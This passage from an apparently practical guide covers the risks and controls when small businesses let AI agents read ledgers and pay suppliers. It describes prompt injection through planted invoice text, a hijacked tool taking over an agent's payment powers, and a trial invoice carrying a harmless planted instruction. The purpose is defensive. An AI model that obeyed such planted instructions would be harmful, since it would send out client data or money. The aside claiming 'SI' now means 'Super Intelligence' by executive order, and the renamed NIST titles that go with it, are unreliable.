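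Banks in both places also check whether a payee's name matches the account number, and euro-area banks have had to offer this check since October 2025. Citi, by contrast, warns American customers that the receiving bank may pay by account number alone, even if the account belongs to someone other than the named payee.

Even with these rules, six banks, including Britain's NatWest and the Dutch bank ING, said in September that it was unclear who is liable when an agent makes a purchase, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026).

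### Client data and the FTC Safeguards Rule

A bookkeeper or tax preparer who connects an agent to clients' records also puts those clients at risk. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission's Safeguards Rule requires certain non-bank financial businesses, expressly including income tax preparers, to protect customer information. The rule protects information about individuals who use a service for personal or household purposes. A practice that only keeps books for companies may therefore fall outside it, though client contracts and state privacy laws can impose similar duties. The rule does not apply to the design firm, which is not a financial business.

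A tax preparer must put someone in charge of security, limit access to what each user needs, encrypt customer data and require more than a password to reach it. The preparer must also choose service providers that can protect the data, require them by contract to do so and reassess them periodically. An AI company that receives clients' tax records would normally count as a service provider. A preparer who pastes returns into a personal chatbot account without checking how the company stores them would struggle to show compliance.

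Practices with records on fewer than 5,000 consumers are exempt from some paperwork, including the written risk assessment and incident response plan. They must still control access and oversee providers. If someone obtains the unencrypted data of 500 or more consumers without permission, the practice must notify the FTC within 30 days of discovering it. An agent reads records unencrypted, so a planted instruction that made it send out 600 clients' details could trigger this duty.

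### Whether insurance covers an agent's payment

Insurance for stolen money usually comes from a crime policy or the crime section of a cyber policy. Wording varies, but three types of cover are common. Computer fraud cover pays when a criminal uses a computer to cause a transfer. Funds transfer fraud cover pays when a criminal sends the bank an instruction in the firm's name without the firm's knowledge. Social engineering cover pays when a criminal deceives an employee into sending money. Its limit is often much lower, and some policies pay only if the firm confirmed new bank details by phone.

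The stolen token fits funds transfer fraud cover fairly well, because the thief sends the instruction. Cover for the planted invoice is less certain, because the firm's own agent sends the payment, and a policy that covers the deception of an "employee" may not cover the deception of software. If the policy requires a phone call before any payment to a new account, the firm could also lose cover if its agent pays without one.

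Courts have disagreed about whether insurance covers losses from fake supplier emails, even when the victims are human. In 2018, one federal appeals court required an insurer to cover a Michigan manufacturer that had sent about $834,000 to an impostor. The same year, another ruled that an insurer did not have to cover Aqua Star, a seafood importer that had lost more than $700,000 in a similar fraud. Aqua Star's policy excluded losses from data entered by "a natural person" with authority to use its computer system, and its employees had entered the fraudster's bank details. An AI agent is not a natural person, so the exclusion might not apply if an agent had entered the details. An insurer could argue that the owner who set up the agent was the person responsible.

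No crime is involved in the $45,000 payment for a $450 invoice, so crime insurance would normally not cover it. A bookkeeping practice that made this mistake with a client's money might have a claim under its professional liability policy, unless the policy excludes lost funds or the use of AI. Before letting an agent pay bills unattended, an owner can ask the insurer to confirm in writing whether the policy covers a payment that no employee reviewed.

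## Surveys: what large companies and small businesses actually do

Large businesses are much more likely than small ones to have the policies, staff and login protection that make an AI agent easier to control. In a UK government survey from late 2025, 89% of businesses with at least 250 employees had a written policy covering cyber security risks, compared with 31% of those with fewer than ten. Its figures on AI don't show which permissions either group gives its agents. Officials' accounts of what they hear from industry suggest that large companies also take shortcuts with agents.

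### The controls that official guidance recommends

On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the US government's civilian cyber security agency, announced joint advice on agents from six agencies in five countries. That advice, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), overlaps with a technical guide from one of the six, the US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026). Suppose a company with 2,000 employees follows both, and its agent receives a $4,000 printing bill. The payment would go roughly like this:

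1. The agent signs in as itself. It has its own identity and cryptographic key, and the company's systems refuse any agent that isn't on a central register.
2. The agent obtains a credential for this job. The credential covers only the records and operations the job needs, and it expires when the job ends.
3. A gateway between the agent and its tools intercepts each tool call. It asks a central policy service whether this agent may take this action now, and checks that the payment details are complete and within the expected range.
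4. A filter on outgoing traffic lets the agent contact only approved addresses. Data-loss software, which looks for confidential material leaving the company, can block a message that contains a client list.
5. The company logs the call, with its exact details and the identity behind it, in a place where the agent can't edit the log.
6. An employee who did not prepare the payment approves it. The company has decided in advance which actions need approval, so the agent can't waive this step.

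The last step is part of segregation of duties, which means having different people prepare, approve and reconcile a payment. The six agencies extend the idea to AI agents, with one that reads, one that acts and one that coordinates, much like the two-session split described earlier.

The agencies illustrate the danger with an invented purchasing agent. A company gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. An attacker then takes over a minor tool connected to the agent and inherits its privileges, including the power to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent appears to have done everything. Besides a separate identity for the agent, the company would need narrower permissions and a fresh check on each request.

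The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken strictly, this advice rules out letting an agent pay suppliers, and perhaps letting it read a ledger with client names, though products for small firms already let agents do both. The agencies wrote for government, critical infrastructure and industry, and a small-business owner who followed their advice exactly would have little use for a bookkeeping agent.

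Even a large company can't buy all of this ready-made. The National Security Agency says security gateways that support MCP are limited and still maturing, and urges caution in using them with sensitive data. MCP makes authorization optional and leaves most logging to whoever builds the server. It also doesn't prevent an agent from repeating a request.

Detailed American standards are unfinished. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposed a project on agents' identities at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They asked the public some basic questions, including how to give an agent the minimum necessary access when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. The project would start with large organisations and might cover individuals' agents later. According to NCCoE's *Software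 and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the NIST centre in charge has since published a summary of the comments and is still collecting more, but it has not yet produced the planned practice guide. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which federal agencies must now use in place of "Artificial Intelligence" under an executive order of September 2026.)

A second NIST project will adapt the US government's standard catalogue of security controls to AI. It began with a concept paper in August 2025, and NIST plans separate versions for single agents and groups of agents. So far, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* offers only an annotated outline for predictive AI, meaning systems that forecast or classify.

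Some of the advice also conflicts for a small firm. The National Security Agency prefers a local MCP server for private data, because the data then stays on the firm's own equipment. But NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post by two of its security specialists, warns that local agents often run with the user's full permissions and keep long-lived credentials in ordinary files. Both concerns apply to the design firm's laptop. The post recommends running local agents in a tightly controlled container, which would take more skill than most owners have.

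### How far large companies follow it

The best figures by company size come from the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), which the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned with the Home Office. Ipsos surveyed 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025, including 155 large ones. Of the large businesses, 96% restricted administrator rights to specific users, 90% required two-factor authentication somewhere, and 76% had a formal incident response plan.

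These controls are only a starting point for managing agents. 91% of large businesses used security monitoring tools or monitored user activity. But if an agent works under an employee's login, the monitoring will attribute the agent's actions to the employee, and the company could be unable to tell which payments the agent requested.

Supplier checks were much less common. Of the large businesses, 48% had formally reviewed the security risks from their immediate suppliers, which would include an AI company or the maker of a connector. With 155 businesses in the sample, the true figure could easily be eight points higher or lower, but either way many large companies don't do these reviews.

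DSIT also asked about AI for the first time in this survey. Across all sizes, 31% of businesses were using AI, adopting it or actively considering it. Of these businesses, 24% had security practices for managing its risks, 38% planned to introduce them within 12 months, and 31% had no such plans. The share with practices is probably higher among firms already using AI, because the 24% figure also covers firms that were only considering it and had less reason to prepare. The figure also doesn't show what the practices were, and they could range from a one-line rule against pasting client data into a chatbot to the full set of controls described above.

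For agents specifically, the only evidence is expert observation. NIST reports that people now commonly give agents their personal and work passwords, and that security has come second to features and quick returns in early deployments. Its post draws on public comments and extensive discussions with industry, so it is good evidence that specialists are familiar with the problem. But it gives no percentages, and people who comment on a security project may be unusually alert to bad practice.

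### Security at firms with fewer than 50 staff

The five-person design firm would be a "micro" business in the UK survey, meaning one with fewer than ten employees. Small businesses have 10 to 49 and medium ones 50 to 249.

| Practice | Micro | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written policy covering cyber risks | 31% | 52% | 75% | 89% |
| Continuity plan that covers cyber security | 29% | 44% | 73% | 85% |
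| Staff training in the past year | 14% | 33% | 54% | 84% |
| Review of immediate suppliers' risks | 12% | 22% | 30% | 48% |
| Outside cyber security provider | 44% | 64% | 70% | 42% |

The gaps in the first three rows are far too wide to be sampling error, but they may not hold for the smallest operators. DSIT estimates that 43% of businesses, or about 612,000, noticed a breach or attack, which implies a total of 1.4 million businesses. The UK has more than five million private businesses, most without employees, so the survey apparently leaves out most sole traders.

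Among micro businesses, 43% used two-factor authentication, compared with 79% of medium businesses and 90% of large ones. The figure for micro businesses had risen from 35% a year earlier. Small businesses declined on some measures, and the share with a written policy fell from 59% to 52%.

The two-factor figures are generous because DSIT counted any business that required a second factor for its network or any application. A firm that protects its email this way but not its AI account would count. A second factor at sign-in also does little to stop a thief who has already copied an access token.

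Payment controls are harder to compare. DSIT's list of 15 technical rules and controls includes an agreed process for dealing with fraudulent emails and websites, which 58% of all businesses and 94% of large ones had. It doesn't include having a second person approve payments or phoning a supplier before changing its bank details. Those two checks would do more to stop the altered-account fraud described earlier than most of the controls on the list.

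In the previous year, an estimated 3% of UK businesses, or about 43,000, suffered a fraud that resulted from a cyber breach or attack. Among those that reported a cost, the median was £500, and a tenth of cases cost £15,000 or more. These are the firms' own estimates, and they don't show whether an AI agent was involved.

Software companies have published more optimistic adoption figures. BILL, which sells software for paying bills and managing expenses, reports that 86% of leaders use AI in financial operations but only 19% trust it completely. In Anthropic's survey of small businesses, half of respondents named data security as their main hesitation about AI.

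BILL's 86% is about four times the 21% of UK businesses that told DSIT they had adopted any AI tools. If the two groups were similar, BILL's figure should be lower, because DSIT's question covered other uses besides finance. Differences in country, date and who answered probably explain most of the gap. BILL asked leaders, whereas 45% of the businesses in the UK sample considered AI irrelevant to them. For a typical small firm, the UK figure is the better guide to adoption in 2025, though it is probably too low for late 2026.

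Both companies also have a product to sell, and their surveys measured attitudes rather than behavior. An owner may trust an agent completely but use it only to read reports, or give it write access without fully trusting it because the connector came that way.

### Why small firms have fewer controls

The most obvious explanation is that one person does every job. The UK survey supports this for security. At micro businesses, the person most responsible for security was an owner, chief executive or other senior manager in 56% of cases, and someone in an IT role in only 3%. At small businesses it was most often an office manager. These are the respondents' job titles, so they are only a rough guide to staffing. A sole trader can't divide the steps of a payment among three people, and although a five-person firm could, the figures don't show how many do.

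Lack of staff can't be the whole explanation, because small firms also hire outside help. Micro businesses were about as likely as large ones to have an outside security provider, and small businesses were considerably more likely. It is unclear whether these providers check AI connectors, and an owner who connects Claude to QuickBooks from a menu may never tell them.

Little evidence supports price as a cause, though it is plausible. Some controls come only with business plans, such as the per-tool settings in Claude's Team and Enterprise plans. But most online services include two-factor authentication at no extra charge, and 57% of micro businesses either didn't require it or didn't know whether they did. DSIT also asked 267 businesses without cyber insurance why they had none. 19% called it too expensive, while 39% had not been aware of it and 34% said it wasn't a budget priority. Insurance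 differs from software controls, but the answers suggest that cost may matter less than whether the owner has heard of the protection.

Speed is a better-supported explanation, though the evidence again comes from observation rather than counts. NIST notes that a long-lived key is often the fastest way to get an agent working, and that consumers will keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also the easy one. The National Security Agency adds that developers can set up MCP servers quickly without fully understanding the risks. PocketSmith's one-click full access shows how a product can encourage users to choose speed over security. No experiment has established how many owners would choose read-only access if it were equally quick.

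NIST sees the same habit in large companies, so speed alone can't explain why small firms lag behind. The difference may be administrator rights. Nearly all large businesses restrict them, so an employee may need permission to install a connector. At the design firm, the person who wants the agent is also the administrator, so no one else has to approve it. This explanation is plausible, but the survey doesn't test it.

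Official advice also reaches few small firms. Only 13% of micro businesses had heard of the Small Business Guide from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Among businesses of all sizes that knew of at least one government scheme or guide in the survey, 46% had done nothing in response. In interviews, one owner asked for a really simple guide to what a small business needs to think about, and another had turned to his grandchildren, who went "too deep" for him. Guidance about cryptographic identities and policy decision points is unlikely to help either owner.

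Many firms rely on the seller's reputation instead. In the UK survey, 38% of businesses said security was not a major concern when they bought software because they bought from established companies. If owners treat AI connectors the same way, they will probably accept whatever permissions Intuit or Anthropic requests. Buying from established companies helps them avoid malicious products, but not unnecessary permissions.

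Finally, most owners have had little reason to worry. Among businesses that had noticed a breach or attack, the median cost of the most disruptive one was £0. For micro and small businesses, the cost was £4,000 or less in 95% of cases. Owners who have had such small losses may be right to spend their time on other things. But these figures come from a period when few small firms had an agent that could send money.

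### What a survey of agent permissions would need to ask

A useful survey would start with what the agent can do, since "Do you use AI?" covers everything from drafting emails to paying suppliers. It would need at least these questions:

- Which systems can the agent reach: the ledger, the bank feed or a payment service?
- Does it connect with the owner's password, through an aggregator, or through a hosted or local connector?
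- Can it only read, prepare drafts for someone to release, or make changes at once?
- Who releases payments, and does that person check the account number against a record the agent can't edit?
- Is there a cap, and does the bank enforce it or only the agent's own settings?
- How long has the firm used the agent, and has it ever sent a wrong payment, leaked data or made entries that someone had to reverse?

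Owners may not know the answers. In the UK survey, 22% of businesses didn't know whether they had cyber insurance, even though the interviewer spoke to the person most responsible for security. An interviewer could get better answers by asking the owner to open the list of connected apps and read out the permissions. A survey of agent use should also include firms without agents, so that researchers can tell whether firms with agents lose more to fake invoices than firms where a person pays the bills.

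A survey the size of DSIT's could measure permissions but not losses. It would include roughly 440 businesses with AI tools, enough to estimate, within about five percentage points, what share grant write access. Losses are presumably much rarer. If 1% of firms with a connected agent lost money through it each year, estimating that rate to within half a point would take about 1,500 such firms. If only one business in 20 had connected an agent to its accounts, finding that many would take a random sample of some 30,000 businesses.

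Accounting services could answer part of the question without a survey, because they already record the permissions, or scopes, granted to each connected app. Xero could publish how many AI apps have read-only access and how many can change the books. The same count from QuickBooks would be much less informative, because its single accounting scope always allows both reading and changing the books.

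## Setting up an agent in a small business: limits, effort and remaining exposure

The design firm can start using an agent without giving it any control over money, then add access in three stages. A month or two at each stage is enough to learn what the agent gets wrong. The setup times below are estimates for an owner who already knows the accounting program.

| | Stage 1: reports | Stage 2: drafts | Stage 3: small purchases |
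|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent gets | Exported files or a read-only connection | Supplier invoices, plus lists of suppliers and ledger accounts | A capped card on a separate account |
| Who approves | The owner chooses the files | The owner checks and enters every draft | The owner sets the cap and refills the account, but doesn't approve each purchase |
| Setup time | One hour | Four to five hours, including a trial | Two hours, plus the wait for a new account |
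| Running cost | AI subscription and 15 minutes a month | Up to two more hours a month, plus a bookkeeper's fee | Bank fees of $0 to $30 a month and a five-minute check each week |
| Money the agent can move alone | $0 | $0 | Up to $1,000 |

### Stage 1: reports from files or read-only access

Because QuickBooks has no read-only permission for the ledger, exported files are the safest way to start for a firm that uses it. Each month, the owner exports the profit and loss report, the unpaid bills and the month's transactions, deletes any columns the agent doesn't need, and uploads the files to a chat where web access and all connectors are switched off. A question about spending by category, for example, doesn't require client names.

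An employee can prepare these files without full access to the books. Intuit's *User roles and access rights* describes a reports-only role that hides payroll, contact details and individual transactions, so someone with fuller access would still have to export the transaction list. Reports-only users don't count towards the plan's user limit, which Fortune puts at between one and 25 people.

A firm that uses Xero, Mercury or Brex can choose a read-only connection instead. This avoids the monthly export but usually gives the agent more data than it needs to answer a single question. Mercury advises customers to confirm that they are connecting to its official address, to use temporary chats that don't keep their data, and to check whether the AI provider will train models on that data.

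The agent can still misstate a figure, so the owner should compare its totals with the accounting program's own report before sending them to a lender. An attacker could also distort a summary by planting text in a transaction description, but would have no obvious way to get data out of a chat with no outgoing tools. The AI company does receive a copy of whatever the owner uploads.

### Stage 2: drafts that the owner enters

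Changes made through the QuickBooks connector go straight into the ledger, so drafts need to stay outside it. The owner can give the agent a folder of invoices and ask for a spreadsheet with one row per invoice, showing the supplier, invoice number, date, amount, ledger account and file name. The spreadsheet omits bank details, which the owner keeps in the supplier records.

Once a week, the owner compares each invoice with its spreadsheet row, corrects any errors and enters the bill. The owner should also check that the number of invoice files matches the number of rows, because an invoice the agent left out won't show up as an error in the spreadsheet. For 200 bills, this would take roughly the two hours a month estimated earlier.

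User roles limit people better than they limit connected agents. According to Xero's *Permissions*, a draft-only user sees only the draft invoices they created and related transactions. With Intuit's Bill Pay Elite plan, one role can add bills but not approve or pay them. However, Intuit's *Fix OAuth 2.0 errors and connection issues* says the person connecting an app must be an admin. In Xero's *Allow Invoice only users to use the API*, a customer describes a similar restriction, though the post predates Xero's narrower scopes.

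A restricted role would limit an agent that signs in through a browser as a person does, but browser agents are easier to hijack. The Bill Pay role also lets its user mark bills as paid, so a misled agent could remove an unpaid bill from the owner's list. Custom roles can be narrower, but according to Intuit's *Add and manage custom roles in QuickBooks Online*, they come with the Advanced plan, which is a lot to pay for one agent.

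Having the agent only draft payments doesn't protect the firm from a well-made fake invoice, because the agent may copy the details correctly and the owner may then pay it. Before paying, the owner therefore has to confirm that someone at the firm ordered the goods and that the supplier's account number hasn't changed.

### A trial with old invoices or a test company

Before relying on the drafts, the owner can give the agent 30 invoices from a month that the bookkeeper has already finished and compare the results. Five awkward documents make the trial more useful:

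- a second copy of a bill
- a blurred amount
- a familiar supplier with a new bank account
- the $12,000 workstation described as "accessories"
- an invoice containing a harmless instruction, such as to write "urgent" in every row

If the agent writes "urgent", it has followed an instruction in a document, and the owner should not give it any tool that sends data or money. If it ignores the instruction, the owner has learned only that this wording failed.

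Even if the agent made no errors on the 30 ordinary invoices, and they were a random sample, its true error rate could still be as high as 9.5% at the 95% confidence level. The trial can show whether the drafts are worth checking, but not whether the owner can stop checking them. A new trial is needed if the model changes.

An agent with a connector needs a test company, but the spreadsheet method doesn't, because the agent never touches the books. Apideck's *How to connect to the Intuit Enterprise Suite API* explains that Intuit issues one pair of keys for test companies and another for live ones. A connector that holds only the test pair therefore can't reach the firm's real invoices. For Xero, a developer can register a separate test app and connect it to the Demo Company. Someone without these skills can use the spreadsheet method instead.

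### Locked months and independent copies

A closing date protects finished months from later changes. In QuickBooks, an admin sets it in the "Advanced" tab of "Account and settings" after reconciling the accounts. Intuit's *Close your books in QuickBooks Online* describes two versions. One shows a warning that anyone can click past, and the other also requires a password. The owner should use the version with a password and keep that password out of any file or browser the agent can open.

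The lock appears to be stricter for connected apps than for people. In a support thread, an Intuit employee explains an error message that says apps can't update a closed period and the user must make the change on the QuickBooks website. An agent using the website through an admin's login could still move the closing date. Intuit's "Exceptions to Closing Date" report lists later changes, and someone other than the agent should read it each month.

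Xero has two lock dates. According to Dext, which makes software for processing receipts, the period lock stops everyone except users with the adviser role from changing locked entries, and the adviser lock stops advisers too. An owner who has the adviser role therefore needs the adviser lock. Chargebee, a billing software company, confirms that connected software can't change a locked period.

Neither program's lock protects the current month, so the firm also needs a copy of its books that the agent can't reach. Each month, the owner can export the general ledger, supplier list, unpaid invoices and unpaid bills to an encrypted drive, then unplug it. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) recommends offline or off-site backups that nobody can alter, and regular practice restoring them. For a small firm, practice can mean opening the files and checking that the totals match. A bookkeeper could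 rebuild the books from an export, although QuickBooks can't restore them from it in one step.

### A separate place for the agent to work

An agent that runs on the owner's laptop should have its own user account there, which takes about half an hour to set up and costs nothing:

1. Create a standard account, without administrator rights, and use it only for the agent.
2. Don't add the owner's email, password manager or cloud storage.
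3. Use a new browser profile and leave synchronisation off, because it would bring in the owner's saved passwords.
4. Copy in only the invoices and lists needed for the current task.
5. Keep the bank's app and approval codes on a phone that the agent can't control.

Windows and macOS normally stop one standard user from opening another's private documents. This protection is weaker than using a spare laptop, and it doesn't stop the agent from sending out files it can open. The owner should therefore switch off web access and outgoing email as well while the agent reads invoices.

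If the agent runs on an AI company's servers, isolating the laptop achieves much less, because the agent reaches the firm's data through connectors. The equivalent step is to disconnect email and cloud storage before starting a bookkeeping chat. If the owner later wants the agent to answer suppliers, they can start a new chat with the ledger disconnected.

### Stage 3: small purchases from a separate account

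The third stage suits small online purchases such as stock photos and printer ink. The design firm opens a second account, puts $1,000 in it and gives the agent a debit card with a weekly limit of $250. The owner refills the account by hand. The agent can prepare the $4,000 printing bill, but the owner pays it from the operating account.

If the owner checks the account every Monday, the agent can usually waste no more than $250 before someone notices, or $500 if the weekly allowance resets between two checks. If nobody looks for a month, the balance limits the loss to $1,000, provided the account has no overdraft and no automatic transfers from the operating account. Mercury's *Pricing that fits your business* promises no overdraft fees, but the balance could still fall below zero without a fee, so the owner should ask the bank whether it allows that.

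A second account under the same login doesn't protect against someone who steals that login. The firm needs to either give the agent access only to the card or open the second account at another bank.

Mercury's *Agent cards* describes a virtual card for AI agents. A person creates it in the app and sets a daily, weekly or monthly limit. The agent can't raise the limit or unfreeze the card. The agent can create ordinary virtual cards but can't read their numbers. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards*, a firm can also restrict the merchants and spending categories. The Paypers reports that Mercury now offers its spending product to businesses that bank elsewhere, so a firm doesn't have to move its main account.

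The agent gets the card number through Mercury's programming interface or command-line tool, which is awkward for a non-developer. The owner could instead save the card at one online shop and let the agent order only there, and then it may never see the full number. Once an agent has the number, Mercury can't control how the AI provider stores it.

Some virtual cards may let the agent change their spending limits. *Privacy.com*, Anthropic's directory page for another card service's connector, lists tools that create cards, reveal their numbers, unpause them and change their limits. Unless the owner can block those tools at the card service itself, the agent can change the cap meant to restrain it.

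Even a firm cap leaves some exposure. The agent could buy the wrong product from a real shop, or sign up for a $40 monthly plan with a one-year commitment. The card would decline charges above the limit, but the business might still owe the money.

The time saved may also be small. If the agent makes 15 purchases a month and each approval takes a minute, stage 3 saves the owner 15 minutes, but four weekly checks take about 20 minutes. The design firm would probably do better to stay at stage 2 and pay for small purchases itself. Stage 3 makes more sense for a firm with many small orders that can't wait for the owner.

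### Which bank controls stop which payments

Some bank controls limit the money a firm sends. Others limit attempted withdrawals by outsiders, such as a fraudster who has learned the firm's account and routing numbers from a leak. Several popular fraud services stop only withdrawals, so they would not stop a payment sent by a misled agent with payment access.

Positive pay is one of these. The accountant Gene Marks describes how it works in *Check fraud is rising. Here’s how businesses can protect themselves* (2026). For cheques, the firm sends its bank a list of those it has written, and the bank rejects any that don't match. For ACH, the network that carries ordinary US bank transfers, the firm lists the companies that may withdraw money, and the bank rejects the rest. Marks cites industry estimates that only about 35% of eligible businesses use it. Positive pay would not stop the agent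 from sending $4,000 to the wrong supplier.

A debit block rejects all ACH withdrawals, while a filter lets some through. Old National's *Small Business ACH Blocks & Filters* shows that customers can set rules by amount or block an account completely. A complete block suits the agent's small account because no company needs to withdraw from it by ACH. A filter works better on the operating account, where a complete block would also reject withdrawals by the payroll service and the tax office.

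Chase reserves the ACH block for its higher-tier business accounts, but every business checking customer can review cheques online and cap their amount (*Three types of fraud protection*). IncredibleBank charges separately for ACH protection, which costs $390 in the first year (*Protect Your Business with Positive Pay*). Newtek Bank includes both cheque and ACH protection with an account that has no monthly fee (*Positive Pay*). A firm with $60,000 in its account would do well to compare banks' terms for this protection before paying for it.

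A list of permitted payees limits whom the agent can pay. In Australia, CommBank's *User roles* lets an administrator restrict a user to payees saved in the firm's address book. Mercury's connector has a similar limit, as noted earlier. The list works only if the agent can't edit it, and it doesn't stop a duplicate or an inflated payment to a real supplier.

Requiring a second person to approve payments covers more kinds of error. Wise lets business customers with a balance require one or two approvers. Revolut offers the feature only on its Grow, Scale and Enterprise plans (*Transfer approval processes*). Mercury lets a firm set approval thresholds by amount and a daily maximum for each person, and payments above these limits need review (*Navigating approvals* gives the steps). A firm with two admins can also require both to agree before anyone changes these rules.

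The default settings may be weaker than the owner expects. Mercury's *Enforcing separation of duties for per-payment approvals* explains that an approver who creates a payment can normally approve it too. A switch prevents this, but it doesn't cover expense claims.

| Limit | What it stops | Price and availability for small accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Separate account | Losses above its balance | No monthly fee at Mercury; NerdWallet's *Best Banks for Small Business of June 2026* (2026) lists Bluevine as another |
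| Agent card | Card spending above the cap | Mercury, for debit and credit cards |
| Second approver | Payments sent by one person alone | Wise business accounts with a balance; some Revolut plans |
| Positive pay for cheques | Altered and forged cheques | Usually $25 to $100 a month; free at IncredibleBank and with Newtek Bank's no-fee account |
| ACH block or positive pay | Withdrawals by unlisted companies | Free on three Chase account types and at Newtek Bank; $30 to set up and $30 a month at IncredibleBank |

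Bank alerts don't stop a payment, but they shorten the time before the owner notices it. Of the factors that determine the worst-case loss, that delay is the easiest for a small firm to reduce. The owner should have the bank send an alert to a phone for every outgoing payment and every new payee. Alerts sent to the shared inbox are less reliable because an agent that manages the inbox could archive them.

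### What a sole owner can do instead of dividing the work

A sole trader can't have a colleague approve payments, and some banks' approval rules don't apply when there is only one user. Brex, for instance, requires a second admin to approve a payment that an admin initiates, unless the account has only one admin. At Mercury, a sole owner who switches on separation of duties would block their own payments, because nobody else could approve them.

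The best substitute is to have the agent prepare payments and the owner approve them. The Stripe and Mercury approval steps described earlier allow this even for a sole owner, and Stripe also lets the owner review requests in its mobile app.

The owner should approve payments on a phone, not in the browser where the agent works. An agent that controls the browser might press the approval button itself, or cover the real payment details with false ones. U.S. Bank lets a business use its ACH payment service only after a registered phone has been on file for at least three business days. Such a delay hinders someone who has stolen the password and tries to register another phone.

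Changes to a supplier's bank details need a separate check. The FBI recommends confirming them through a second channel, and Kris Edwards, head of fraud prevention at Fifth Third Bank, advises calling back on a known number in WVXU's *How Ohio small businesses can protect against AI-powered fraud*. The owner can do this in five minutes:

1. Take the supplier's phone number from an old contract or a paper list, not from the new email or a record that the agent can edit.
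2. Ask the supplier to read out the new account number. Reading it to them invites a careless "yes".
3. Type the details in personally and note the date and the name of the person who confirmed them.

An outside bookkeeper can provide the independent review that a second employee would do in a larger firm. Intuit has a role for accountants that gives access to the books but no power to pay bills, available when the client uses QuickBooks Advanced or Bill Pay Elite. Once a month, the bookkeeper should get the statement directly from the bank and match it to the ledger line by line. The review should also cover new suppliers, changed bank details, changes to closed months and the list of connected apps.

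Checking a random sample of entries is quick, but it misses rare errors. If five of the month's 200 entries are wrong and the bookkeeper checks 20, the chance of finding at least one is about 41%. If only one is wrong, the chance is 10%. The bookkeeper should therefore check every large purchase and every first payment to a supplier, and sample the rest. At an assumed rate of $75 an hour, a two-hour review would cost $150 a month.

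A monthly review comes too late to recover most stolen money, so the owner's alerts and weekly check have to catch fraudulent payments. The monthly review can still catch bookkeeping errors, such as a workstation purchase filed in the wrong category, before the tax return.

### What to do after a suspected loss

The owner should call the bank before trying to work out whether the agent was hacked, misled or wrong. The Secret Service warns that criminals move stolen funds within minutes. If a second person is available, they can disconnect the agent during the call.

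1. **Stop further payments.** Freeze the agent's card and call the bank on the number printed on a card or statement. Ask it to block outgoing payments, cancel any that are pending and secure the login.
2. **Request the money back.** Ask for a recall or reversal, and for the "hold harmless" letter or letter of indemnity that the receiving bank may want. These documents promise to cover that bank if the recall turns out to be unjustified.
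3. **Revoke the agent's access.** Stop any running task, then remove the connection in the bank or accounting service as well as in the AI product. At Brex, for example, the list is under "Personal settings", then "Connected integrations". A local connector's client secret also needs replacing.
4. **Report the theft.** In the United States, file a complaint at the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) with the full transaction details, whatever the amount. Ask the local police for a report, which the bank may need to reverse a wire.
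5. **Save the evidence.** Keep the chat, the tool log, the invoice and the accounting program's activity log before anyone deletes or corrects them.
6. **Look for a second attack.** From a clean device, change the passwords for email, the bank and the AI account. Check for email forwarding rules, altered supplier records and scheduled payments.

The owner's deadline depends on the type of payment. These are the usual US limits for business accounts, but the bank's own deadline may be earlier.

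| Payment | Time limit | What the bank can do |
|---|---|---|
| Wire | No guaranteed recall once the receiving bank accepts it | Ask for a freeze and a return |
| ACH payment the firm sent | Five banking days after settlement | Reverse a duplicate, a wrong amount or a wrong recipient |
| ACH withdrawal the firm didn't authorise | Two banking days after settlement, so the firm should report it by the next business day | Return it |
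| Instant payment | Final on arrival | Ask the recipient's bank to return it |
| Card purchase | Often up to 120 days, depending on the reason | Open a dispute |

The five-day ACH rule is for errors. It would cover the agent's $45,000 payment of a $450 bill, but it less clearly covers a $4,000 payment to the account listed in the altered supplier record. To recover that payment, the firm depends on the receiving bank's cooperation and on money still being in the account.

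The FBI can ask the receiving bank to freeze an account through its Financial Fraud Kill Chain. According to the FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process*, the process froze 61% of the money in 3,574 domestic cases in 2025. For international cases the figure was about 52%. In one case that August, home buyers had wired more than $449,000 to a fraudster, and their lawyers couldn't reach the receiving bank. The full amount was still there when the FBI's team got through.

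A small firm shouldn't count on similar odds. The domestic cases involved an average of about $233,000, and the FBI starts the process only if a case meets its criteria. Even when money is frozen, it has not yet been returned to the victim. Older guides give stricter conditions. Lewis Brisbois' *The Financial Fraud Kill Chain* gives a limit of 72 hours, and BankUnited's *How to Respond and Develop a Plan for BEC* describes the process as limited to international wires above $50,000. The FBI now also handles domestic transfers, so an owner with a smaller loss should still file, preferably the same day.

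### Enterprise controls a small firm can skip

The design firm has only one agent, so it can keep a note of the agent's connections, their permissions and where to revoke them. It doesn't need the central register of cryptographic identities that a company with hundreds of agents needs to tell which agent did what. Giving the agent its own card or key provides most of the same benefit.

A gateway that checks every tool call against a central policy is also a poor use of the owner's time. Someone has to write the rules, update them when a connector changes and fix the gateway when it blocks a legitimate bill. The firm has a $1,000 account and no write connection, so the gateway would have much less to protect. Splitting the work among several specialised agents takes similar upkeep, and two separate chats are enough for an occasional task.

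Data-loss prevention software and round-the-clock monitoring need someone to investigate their alarms. The owner can reduce the risk with less effort by removing client names from an export before uploading it. A long security questionnaire is unlikely to get a useful answer from Intuit or Anthropic, so the owner should use the time to check the permissions that the firm has granted. The Safeguards Rule still requires tax preparers to oversee their providers.

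PNC warns small businesses that rigid approval rules can also delay payments and encourage workarounds that increase risk. At the design firm, the likely workaround is that the owner, tired of approving $12 purchases, gives the agent the main bank login. A capped card for those purchases would be safer than an approval rule the owner won't follow.

For a bookkeeping practice with 40 clients, some of the larger controls start to be worth the expense, because a single agent login that reaches all 40 sets of books could leak or damage them all. The practice should use a separate connection and workspace for each client, keep logs that the agent can't edit, and pay an outside security provider to check the setup before it handles real records.
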